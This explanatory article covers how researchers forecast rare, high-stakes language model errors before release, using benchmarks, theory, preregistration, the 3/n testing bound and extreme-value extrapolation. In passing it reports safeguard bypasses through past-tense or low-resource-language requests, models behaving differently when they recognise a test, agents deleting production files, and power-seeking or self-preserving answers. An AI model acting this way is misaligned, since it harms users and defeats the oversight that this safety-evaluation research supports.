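# Theory-driven prediction of high-stakes model errors before deployment

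## What deployment errors are and how evaluators look for them

Theory-driven prediction of model errors is an approach to AI safety in which researchers use an explanation of why a model fails to predict where it will go wrong after release. The more common approach is to test the model on many inputs and record its mistakes. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both to look for dangerous faults before the public finds them. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Deployment is the use of a released model by real users or inside real systems, and a deployment error is a wrong output or action that occurs during that use.

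### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

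The product is a base model, which only completes text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, adds that base models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately, including misinformation.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next. People rank the model's outputs, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with a program, such as a unit test or a check against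 the known answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on post-training, describes fine-tuning as teaching form, preference training as teaching taste, and reinforcement learning against a program as teaching judgment.

None of these objectives is quite what the developer wants. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* notes that predicting the next word in a sequence only partly coincides with giving people accurate and helpful information. The developer also doesn't choose how the network meets the objective. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. An engineer can look for faults in an ordinary program by reading its code, but a language model has no comparable text to read.

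Before release, the developer usually builds the model into a larger system with a chat interface, filters and web access. Some systems also give the model tools and let it plan and act with little supervision, which makes it an agent. After release, the developer no longer controls the inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible inputs of just twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. An agent's inputs also include the files, web pages and error messages it encounters, which depend partly on its own earlier actions. Small changes in wording can also change how a model responds. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to bypass a model's safety training. A tester who tried only the present tense would have recorded a refusal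 and missed the failure.

### Severe errors and frequent errors

A high-stakes error is a wrong output or action whose consequences are severe or hard to reverse, however rare it is. For example, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, October 2026) reported that an AI agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, and the deletion erased months of work.

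By contrast, some errors are frequent but low-stakes. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to count the letters in a list. When the right answer was 29, GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time. A user who notices such a mistake can count again.

An error rate measures how often a model makes mistakes, but not how much harm each mistake does. Suppose one model miscounts something in one conversation out of ten, and another wipes a server in one out of a million. The first model's error rate is a hundred thousand times higher, yet few companies would prefer the second. Errors as rare as one in a million may also never appear in a test of practical size.

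The severity of an error depends on where the model is working as well as on the model itself. A mistaken delete command does far more harm to the only copy of a file than to a scratch copy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI could fail, warns that benchmarks may omit the tools, users and permissions that determine how consequential a system's behaviour is outside the benchmark. Speed also matters, because a person has little chance to step in when an agent acts quickly. In an incident described in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a coding agent allegedly did its damage in under two minutes. Evaluators who want to forecast high-stakes errors therefore need to know something about where the model will work, but much of that is undecided before release.

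### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a model and those it receives later. For example, models are trained on far more English than Zulu. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models tend to perform worse in less common languages and that a request in such a language can sometimes bypass their safeguards. A developer who tests refusals in English may correctly find them reliable in English, but that finding would not carry over to a user who writes in Zulu.

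Shift is hard to guard against because a model can succeed in testing for reasons that hold only there. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a classifier would do well on a test set of anglers' photographs, and presumably much worse on pictures from an underwater camera. Evaluators would find the fault only if they suspected that fingers mattered or happened to test a picture of a fish without them.

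### What the usual checks yield

Developers rely mainly on benchmarks, red-teaming and targeted safety evaluations.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores are easy to produce and to compare between models, but using them to predict performance in deployment assumes that a model will do about as well on real inputs as on test inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives several reasons to doubt this. Test questions leak into the web text on which models train, and even a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate the score. Benchmarks also saturate. Once every leading model scores near the maximum, the scores no longer separate the models or show what they still get wrong. Two models may also give the same answers through quite different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut.

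There is direct evidence that benchmark scores can miss harmful behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. In a second, medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses over more than 300,000 real interactions. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this mismatch between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap".

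In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour from a model by any means they can think of. They record the failures they find, usually with the inputs that caused them. Because the attackers adapt as they go, they can find failures that no benchmark covers. But it is hard to tell how much they missed, since the results depend on their ingenuity and patience as much as on the model's weaknesses, and a short list of failures may only mean that they stopped looking too soon.

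Each targeted safety evaluation tests for one danger. Some measure ability, such as whether a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Others measure tendency by putting the model in a situation where it could deceive or do harm and counting how often it does. Ability and tendency have to be measured separately because a model that can do something may seldom attempt it. These evaluations come closest to measuring high-stakes errors, but their results can be inconclusive. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Tests of tendency have another weakness, which is that a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

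*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys hundreds of papers on how language models fail at reasoning. According to the survey, researchers typically begin with a simple, intuitive test that exposes a glaring failure, then run a larger study to confirm that the failure is general. This order is sensible, but it means that the search starts from researchers' intuitions. One large group of failures in the survey concerns robustness, where a model solves a problem but fails on a slightly altered version of it.

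### Why a catalogue does not locate the next failure

GPT-4's trouble with counting is a small example of the difficulty. Its accuracy was 97% when the right answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29.

A tester who tried only lists of 30 letters would have passed the model, while one who tried lists of 29 would have added a failure to the catalogue, even though counting 29 letters is no harder than counting 30. That entry would have been accurate but nearly useless for predicting the model's performance on lists of 28 or 31 letters, let alone on a different task.

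Ku and colleagues report an explanation for why a model would count 30 letters more accurately than 29. The number 30 appears more often in ordinary text, and a network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. This explanation also gives testers a reason to check tasks that don't involve counting, such as decoding ciphers, which a record of letter-counting errors would not have led them to try. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words.

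With results for every number from 1 to 100, somebody would probably have noticed that models do well on round numbers, which is part of the case for wide testing. But expecting that pattern to continue is already a modest theory. Whether it extends beyond the tested cases, to ciphers or to medical doses, depends on why it holds. Statistical methods can also learn from past errors to predict new ones without explaining their cause. These methods count as empirical evaluation, and a theory has to predict errors better than they do.

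### Three levels of explanation

Theories of failure differ in where they place the cause, and a scheme from the study of vision helps to sort them. In *Vision* (1982), the British neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. He used a supermarket cash register as the example.

The top level, which Marr called the computational theory, describes what the device does and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, and buying an item and then returning it should leave the customer with the money they started with. Conditions like these define addition. The middle level describes the procedure and how the device represents numbers. For example, it might use Arabic numerals and add from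 the right, carrying whenever a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register, but the machinery is quite different.

Each level leads to different predictions about errors. If a shop starts giving discounts and its register can only add, every discounted bill will be wrong, and anyone who knows what the register computes can predict this without opening it. If the carrying step is faulty, the register will get 12 + 13 right but 18 + 13 wrong. If one wheel is worn, errors will occur wherever that wheel is used. Marr used errors of the second kind, which come from the algorithm, to study human vision. He remarked that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. Perception experiments persuaded Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that their first algorithm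 for depth perception was not the one the brain uses.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. The top level is the training objective, which has the great advantage of being known exactly, because people wrote it down. In a training-task theory, errors are derived from that objective, as in the counting example. This is difficult for a modern assistant because it has been trained on several objectives, and the theorist has to judge how much each still matters. Most arguments that training could give a model harmful goals also start at this level, with what the training rewards.

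Theories borrowed from human psychology belong to the middle level. They rest on the assumption that a model's procedure is similar enough to a human one to fail in similar places. Ku and colleagues give an example from models that process both images and text. Like people, these models easily spot an object with one distinctive feature, but when only a combination of features distinguishes the target, they do worse as the number of other objects grows.

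At the bottom level, researchers study the weights and activity inside the network, looking for a mechanism that produces or reveals a behaviour. The boundary between this level and the middle one is loose. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that work on a network's internals can also recover its representations and algorithms, and Ku and colleagues accept that the distinction is less clear in neural networks. By Sharkey and colleagues' demanding standard, researchers understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal.

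Marr warned that the levels are only loosely connected and that some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them. A theory may therefore correctly predict the errors that arise at its own level and miss the rest, including one that wipes a server. Predicting an error that testers have already found also doesn't help a developer much. To be more useful, a theory's predictions have to be made before the results are known, and they have to identify dangerous errors that testing would miss or find later. Barez and colleagues, who survey research on model internals and are sympathetic to it, describe the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as largely untested.

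## What separates a forecast of errors from an explanation after the fact

A forecast of model errors is a claim about where or how often errors will occur, made before the results are known and open to being proved wrong by them. An accommodation is an explanation fitted to errors already seen. The same claim can be either, depending on when it is made. "GPT-4 miscounts more often when the right answer is an uncommon number" is a forecast if researchers write it down before running the counting test, and an accommodation if they think of it while looking at the results.

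A forecast of errors must be written before the test and be specific enough that a result could contradict it. "This model will sometimes make mistakes with long documents" is too vague, even if written before any test. To turn it into a forecast, the researcher would have to name a length, a comparison and a margin, for example by predicting that the model will answer at least 10% fewer questions correctly about 100-page documents than about 10-page ones.

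### Why a successful prediction counts for more

The philosopher Karl Popper considered a theory scientific only if observations could prove it wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he objected that people could adjust Freud's and Marx's theories to explain anything that happened. Popper also wanted predictions to be risky, meaning that people without the theory would have expected a different result. A forecast that a model will do worse on harder exam questions could be wrong, but it isn't risky, because people would expect the same result without a theory.

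Popper did not think that success made a theory more probable. Philosophers who do think so have to explain why it matters whether the theorist saw the data first, because the theory fits the data equally well either way. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth flip will be heads. Another person writes down predictions for all hundred flips before the first one and gets the first 99 right. Both expect heads on the last flip, but most people would trust only the second person, who seems to have some reliable method.

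Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the difference by overfitting, which means fitting a theory so closely to the data that it captures the noise as well as the pattern. Suppose a tester explains fifty failures with a rule that has a separate exception for every awkward case. The rule covers all fifty and may be useless for the fifty-first. Hitchcock and Sober measure this danger with a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model with adjustable numbers (parameters) will predict new data:

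estimated predictive accuracy = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of parameters. Adding a parameter never worsens the fit, so the first term never falls, but each one subtracts 1 from the total. With natural logarithms, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it makes the observed data at least 2.7 times as probable.

Hitchcock and Sober then imagine two scientists. Penny builds a theory from the first part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before building hers. If an evaluator knows nothing else, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. But if the evaluator can see both theories and calculate their Akaike scores, the evaluator can judge the theories by those scores, and Penny's successful prediction adds no further evidence.

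On this view, timing matters only as a sign of how freely the theorist adjusted the theory. John Maynard Keynes had gone further and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a theory proposed in advance usually has independent reasons behind it, and that those reasons make it credible. Accommodation is harmless in some cases. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, repeat Hitchcock and Sober's example of a woman who measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Nobody would ask her to predict the width first. Marc Lange made a similar point by changing Maher's example so that the 99 flips alternate strictly between tails and heads. Someone who only watched those flips is about as credible on the next one as someone who called them in advance.

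This reply seems right in principle but of limited practical use for theories of model error. Most of these theories are stated in words and have no parameters to count. Researchers can also adjust the tasks, the wording of the prompts and the definition of an error, and readers see only the final choices. Douglas and Magnus argue more generally that scientists never have the complete knowledge that would make prediction redundant. The date of a forecast is a crude substitute for that knowledge, but readers can often check it.

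A forecast can cover errors that have already happened, as long as the forecaster has not used them. For example, in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Park, Mendes and colleagues asked language models to forecast the benchmark scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from task descriptions. The scores came from published papers that the forecasting models might have been trained on, so the researchers included papers that appeared after the forecasting model's training data ended. GPT-5's forecasts missed by an average of 14.8 points on the 2025 papers and 14.7 on the older ones, so their accuracy probably did not come from memorized results alone.

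### Four things to forecast

A forecast can concern a class of inputs, a single input, a rate, or a kind of error that nobody has seen before.

Theories of failure most naturally lead to forecasts about classes of inputs, such as "the model will decode improbable messages less accurately than probable ones". Testers can use such a forecast to decide where to look. The forecast is wrong if the model errs no more often inside the class than outside it, but it does not specify how many users will ever send such an input.

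A forecast for a single prompt gives the chance that the model will fail on it. A hospital could use such forecasts to pass doubtful questions to a doctor. One outcome cannot refute a 10% chance of failure, so evaluators have to score many of these forecasts together.

A rate is the share of outputs, over a stated body of use, that will contain a given error. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast such rates for conversations with ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A forecaster can get a rate right without knowing which conversations will go wrong. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs rates to estimate the total harm an error will do.

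Forecasts of new kinds of error are the hardest to make and to check. The forecaster has to describe the error well enough for other people to recognise it, without having an example. If the error never turns up, the forecast may be wrong, or the testers may have searched in the wrong place. A useful forecast therefore has to include where to search and how many inputs to try. Such forecasts would be especially valuable for high-stakes errors, because developers might otherwise discover a new one only after it has harmed someone.

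### Scoring a forecast against a rival

Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 inputs, a base rate of 5%. Researchers use a theory to flag 100 inputs as risky, and 20 of them turn out to be failures. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are failures, is 20%. Recall, the share of all failures that were flagged, is 40%. The precision is four times the base rate, which looks like a success for the theory.

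Suppose somebody ranks the same inputs by a plain difficulty score, such as how many older models got each one wrong, and flags the top 100. This catches 25 failures.

| Method of choosing 100 inputs | Failures caught | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (on average) | 5 | 5% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Theory | 20 | 20% | 40% | 0.66 |
| Difficulty score | 25 | 25% | 50% | 0.71 |

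On these figures, a developer with time to check 100 inputs would do better with the difficulty score, which requires no account of why the model fails, than with the theory. The theory might still be worth keeping if the difficulty score missed most of the 20 failures the theory predicted. To find out, the researchers could test whether combining the two methods catches more failures than the difficulty score alone at the same number of flags.

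The difficulty score is a purely empirical rival forecast, and it is harder to beat than the simplest rival, a naive baseline. Beating a baseline is one way to measure risk in Popper's sense, because the baseline represents what people would have expected without the theory. Park and colleagues used the average score as their baseline. Guessing that average every time gave a mean error of 23.0 points on the 2025 papers, compared with 14.8 for GPT-5. GPT-5's forecasts clearly contained some useful information, but an error of nearly 15 points on a 100-point scale is still large.

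AUROC, in the last column of the table, is the chance that a predictor ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the predictor gives a graded score, AUROC doesn't depend on how many inputs the evaluator flags, unlike precision and recall. It also doesn't reflect how rare failures are, which matters a great deal for high-stakes errors. The theory in the example flags 40% of failures and about 8% of successes. If failures were one in a million and those percentages stayed the same, AUROC would still be 0.66, but only about one flagged input in 210,000 would be a failure.

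Rates need other measures. A forecaster is well calibrated if the forecast rates match the observed ones, so that errors forecast to occur in 2% of outputs do occur in about 2%. Williams and colleagues score this with a negative log-likelihood. If an error occurs K times in N outputs and the forecast rate was p, the score per output is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. With 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, a forecast of 5% scores 0.199, a forecast of 10% scores 0.215 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.240. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by giving the true rate, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or playing safe. A forecast of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty if the error occurred even once. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half an error to each count and one to the number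 of outputs before they calculate a rate.

When evaluators average this score over several kinds of error, the common ones largely determine the average. Forecasting 6% for an error with a true rate of 5% incurs a penalty more than 600 times as large as forecasting one in ten million for an error with a true rate of one in a million. Underestimating the rare error is surely the worse mistake if that error can wipe a server. Williams and colleagues therefore also report the ratio between the forecast and true rates, dividing the larger by the smaller. By that measure, the forecast is off by a factor of 1.2 for the common error and 10 for the rare one.

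Directional accuracy, a less demanding measure, is the share of forecasts that are right about whether an error will become more or less common. When a rate barely changes, the direction of the change is nearly random, so evaluators may count only the larger changes. This makes the result look better than a developer could expect in practice, because nobody knows before release which changes will be large. Park and colleagues give the same warning about a related test, in which GPT-5 had to predict which of two parts of a benchmark would produce the higher score. It did better on pairs whose scores were far apart, but the size of the gap was known only after the evaluation.

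### Alarms during use

Developers can also try to catch failures while a model is running. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that a high AUROC may be a poor guide to whether an alarm comes in time. They studied three small open models (Apertus, Llama and Mistral) and focused on repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the maximum response length. Their alarms were linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity at each token.

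A simple comparison rule, which flags any response that reaches the maximum length, had an AUROC of at least 0.9988 on every model and beat all the probes on Llama and Mistral. The rule works because every loop runs to the limit and very few healthy responses do. But it flags a loop only at the last token, which is too late to stop it.

De Negri and colleagues designed an evaluation procedure called PREWARN, which counts alarms raised before a failure separately from later ones. Evaluators mark the token at which each failure begins and use separate data to fix the alarm's threshold in advance. In the main tests, they chose a threshold at which about 5% of healthy responses would set off the alarm. The simplest probe raised its first alarm before the loop began in 66% of the loops it flagged on Apertus, 59% on Llama and 26% on Mistral. For random alarms with the same threshold rule, the figures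 were 25%, 34% and 17%. On prompts from sources kept out of training, the Llama probe's figure fell to 20%.

An early warning differs from a forecast made before release because it comes after the developer has released the model and a user has sent a prompt. Software may be able to stop that one response, which could prevent harm, but the warning is too late to help the developer decide whether to release the model or which prompts to test beforehand.

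### Standards for claims about model internals

Researchers who study a network's internals often want to know in advance where a mechanism will fail, a more ambitious aim than raising alarms. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such work can serve as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could show it to be wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and on somewhat different inputs. It is predictive if researchers can use it to derive what the model should do under conditions they have not yet tested. The paper distinguishes this from the usual machine learning sense of "prediction", which covers any model output.

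They illustrate the problem with a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" must be masculine or feminine. Suppose that every doctor in its training data is male and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the translation masculine. It might respond to doctors or to men, and no sentence from the training data can show which. But the two readings lead to different forecasts for a sentence about a female doctor. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model will wrongly use the masculine word for her. Testing that sentence would show which reading is right.

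There is some evidence that real findings fail in this way. Lee and colleagues cite work with sparse autoencoders, a method that breaks a network's internal activity into a long list of simpler features. One feature was linked to refusing requests in text formatted as a chat, but it failed to generalise when researchers gave the same model ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods against their three standards, and none clearly meets all three. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and their example of forecasting a new kind of error is hypothetical. They suggest that people who had never heard of gender bias in translation might discover it from the way a network's features for gender and profession overlap. Still, the three standards are reasonable, and they apply equally well to theories based on training or human psychology.

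### Registering predictions and counting the misses

Preregistration means writing down predictions, and the criteria for judging them, before collecting or examining the data. Some researchers file the document with a public registry and others keep their own record. For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of communicating models, the researchers saved each prediction to a file and recorded the time and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. This kind of record is weaker than a third-party registry because readers have to trust the researchers about the date and about whether other versions existed.

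Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, registered an unusually large number of predictions. The experiments tested whether repeatedly training a model on the same worked solutions makes its reasoning fragile. Sheikh trained one copy of a model on 579 mathematical solutions about eight times each and another on 4,480 solutions once each. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. Both copies then solved about 95% of the test problems. After Sheikh trained the same adapters further on unrelated instructions, the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other stayed at 94.8%. A developer who tested only after the first stage would have missed this difference.

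Sheikh registered 70 predictions for the original experiments, most of them with numerical thresholds. Fifty held, 17 failed at least in part, and three could not be interpreted, for example because the comparison failed a fairness check. Twelve of the 17 failures came from the 26 predictions about an arithmetic task, and five from the 44 about mathematics problems. Sheikh registered another 17 predictions for experiments added in revision, and seven of those failed. One of the seven was about a user who merges the adapter into the model's weights and trains a new one. Sheikh expected the copy trained on repeated solutions to lose at least 5 points more than the other, but the difference was 0.2. Without that failed prediction, a reader might have assumed that the fragility affects everyone who trains the released model further.

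A prediction can also come true even when the idea behind it is wrong. Sheikh predicted that the fragile copy had lost its competence, and the result passed the registered threshold. A later experiment showed that five small updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of it, so Sheikh concluded that the competence had been suppressed rather than lost.

Predictions in other registered studies have been less accurate. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of how much models gain from automatically improved prompts, lists 18 predictions, of which five held, nine failed and four held in part, even though the researchers had already worked extensively with the same measurements. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of models' internal mechanisms, predicted a range of scores for each of twelve word tasks, and all twelve average scores were above the predicted range.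 Capitalising a word, which was meant as a control, was predicted to score at most 0.05 but scored 0.473. Williams and colleagues likewise found no support for their registered hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming unchanged error rates.

Researchers also need a rule for experiments that don't work. In the records for *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains through pre-training, the researchers mark a prediction unscoreable if the experiment fails a validity check, and they never change that to a pass or a failure. They also named in advance some results that would refute their claims. Seven of those conditions applied, and two were met.

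### Biases in the published record

Most forecasts of model errors have no such record, and researchers have little incentive to publish a theory that failed. About a quarter of Sheikh's original predictions failed, as did half of those in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. If nearly every prediction in another part of the literature succeeds, unreported failures are a more likely explanation than exceptional theories. Preregistration helps only partly, because researchers can choose predictions that are easy to meet or leave a registered study unpublished.

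Researchers may also choose test items that suit their theory, which is often good experimental practice. To test whether models favour common numbers, they should compare a common answer with an uncommon one, as in the test with 29 and 30 letters. But a large gap on chosen items only shows that the effect exists. To estimate how many of a model's ordinary errors the theory covers, researchers would need a representative sample of inputs, including many for which the theory makes no prediction.

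Finally, developers often replace a model before anyone can repeat the test. Some theories are retested. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found their predicted pattern of errors again, in a weaker form, in OpenAI's o1. When a pattern disappears from a newer model, the reason can be hard to identify. The theory may have been wrong from the start, the new training may have removed the cause, or the developer may have trained the model on the published examples. In the last case, the model could do well on the old test items and still fail on new ones of the same kind, so a fair retest needs new items as well as a new model.

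## Whether testing alone can rule out rare severe errors

A single test can reveal that a model makes a severe error, but showing that it almost never does so takes an enormous number of tests. Engineers made this argument about aircraft software decades ago, and it applies to language models too:

1. A severe error is tolerable only if its rate is below some very small number r.
2. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n.
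3. To show that the rate is below r, the tester therefore needs about 3/r trials without a failure.
4. The trials must resemble real use, or the result will not apply to it.

### Deriving the 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

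(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When the failure rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit on p after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For example, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after a thousand clean trials.

The table applies the rule to a model that people use a billion times a day.

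| Highest tolerable rate | Clean trials needed | Errors per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A developer who ran 30 million clean trials could still release a model that makes 100 severe errors a day. Even a model with a true error rate of 1 in 100 million, ten times better than required, would fail at least once in 30 million trials about 26% of the time. After one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need 47 million trials in all to meet the requirement.

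Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing alone cannot show that flight software is reliable enough. Such software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this on one machine would take about 340,000 years. In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that a program that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t, if testers know nothing else about it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have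 to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a short conversation costs one cent, 30 million of them cost $300,000, which a large developer could afford. If the test uses long agent tasks that cost $10 each, 30 million of them cost $300 million, and the developer would have to pay that again for the next model.

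Somebody also has to judge the outputs. Over 30 million trials, an automatic judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand would send 30,000 false alarms to human reviewers. If it also missed half the severe errors, the developer would need 60 million trials. The developer can't save effort by reusing prompts either. Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 3,000 prompts gives 30 million outputs but only 3,000 independent draws from the population of prompts, so up to 0.1% of all prompts could still be dangerous.

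Researchers who have tried to get around the argument mostly accept its arithmetic. They try to learn more from each trial, or to sample where failures are more likely.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query may produce 999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the bad output its elicitation probability. Queries with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion will both nearly always pass a single test, but the first is far more dangerous.

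Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query. The researchers can sample many outputs and count the bad ones. If they are interested in one exact sentence, they can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities in a single run.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
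3. Take the ten highest scores. With 1,000 queries, the top score marks the level that about 1 query in 1,000 exceeds, the second marks the level for 2 in 1,000, and so on. Plot the logarithm of these fractions against the scores and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the line passes through a score of −2.5 for 1 query in 100 and −2.0 for 1 in 1,000. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 5 in a million and 6 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is −1.0, or a probability of 6.6%, which is far higher than for any of the 1,000 evaluation queries.

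The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record. One of its central theorems is that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent draws approaches one of three families, whatever the draws measure. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of the fraction of draws above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. They support this choice with an analogy to how models improve during training, but don't prove it.

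The same line gives three forecasts. One is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which they call the worst-query risk. Another is the share of queries above some threshold, such as 50%. The last is the chance of at least one bad output when each query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one bad output can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a bad output, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

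### How accurate the extrapolations were

In the main test, a version of Claude fine-tuned to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base models, and most of the tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence.

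The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a higher figure of 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error over all the forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. The method therefore usually gave a useful forecast but was sometimes off by several orders of magnitude, with no indication in advance of which forecasts would be wrong.

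Fitting a line to the top ten scores still worked better than a simple alternative, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The bell curve forecasts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. They were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake.

The results for misaligned actions were more mixed. The researchers wrote about 100,000 system prompts (instructions that set up a model for a particular job) and measured how likely Claude was to choose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of this likelihood under the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the bell curve's forecasts were off by 0.12. But developers most need a forecast when no evaluation prompt has led the model to prefer the bad answer. In those cases the method's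 advantage was much smaller, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined scores over sets of ten questions.

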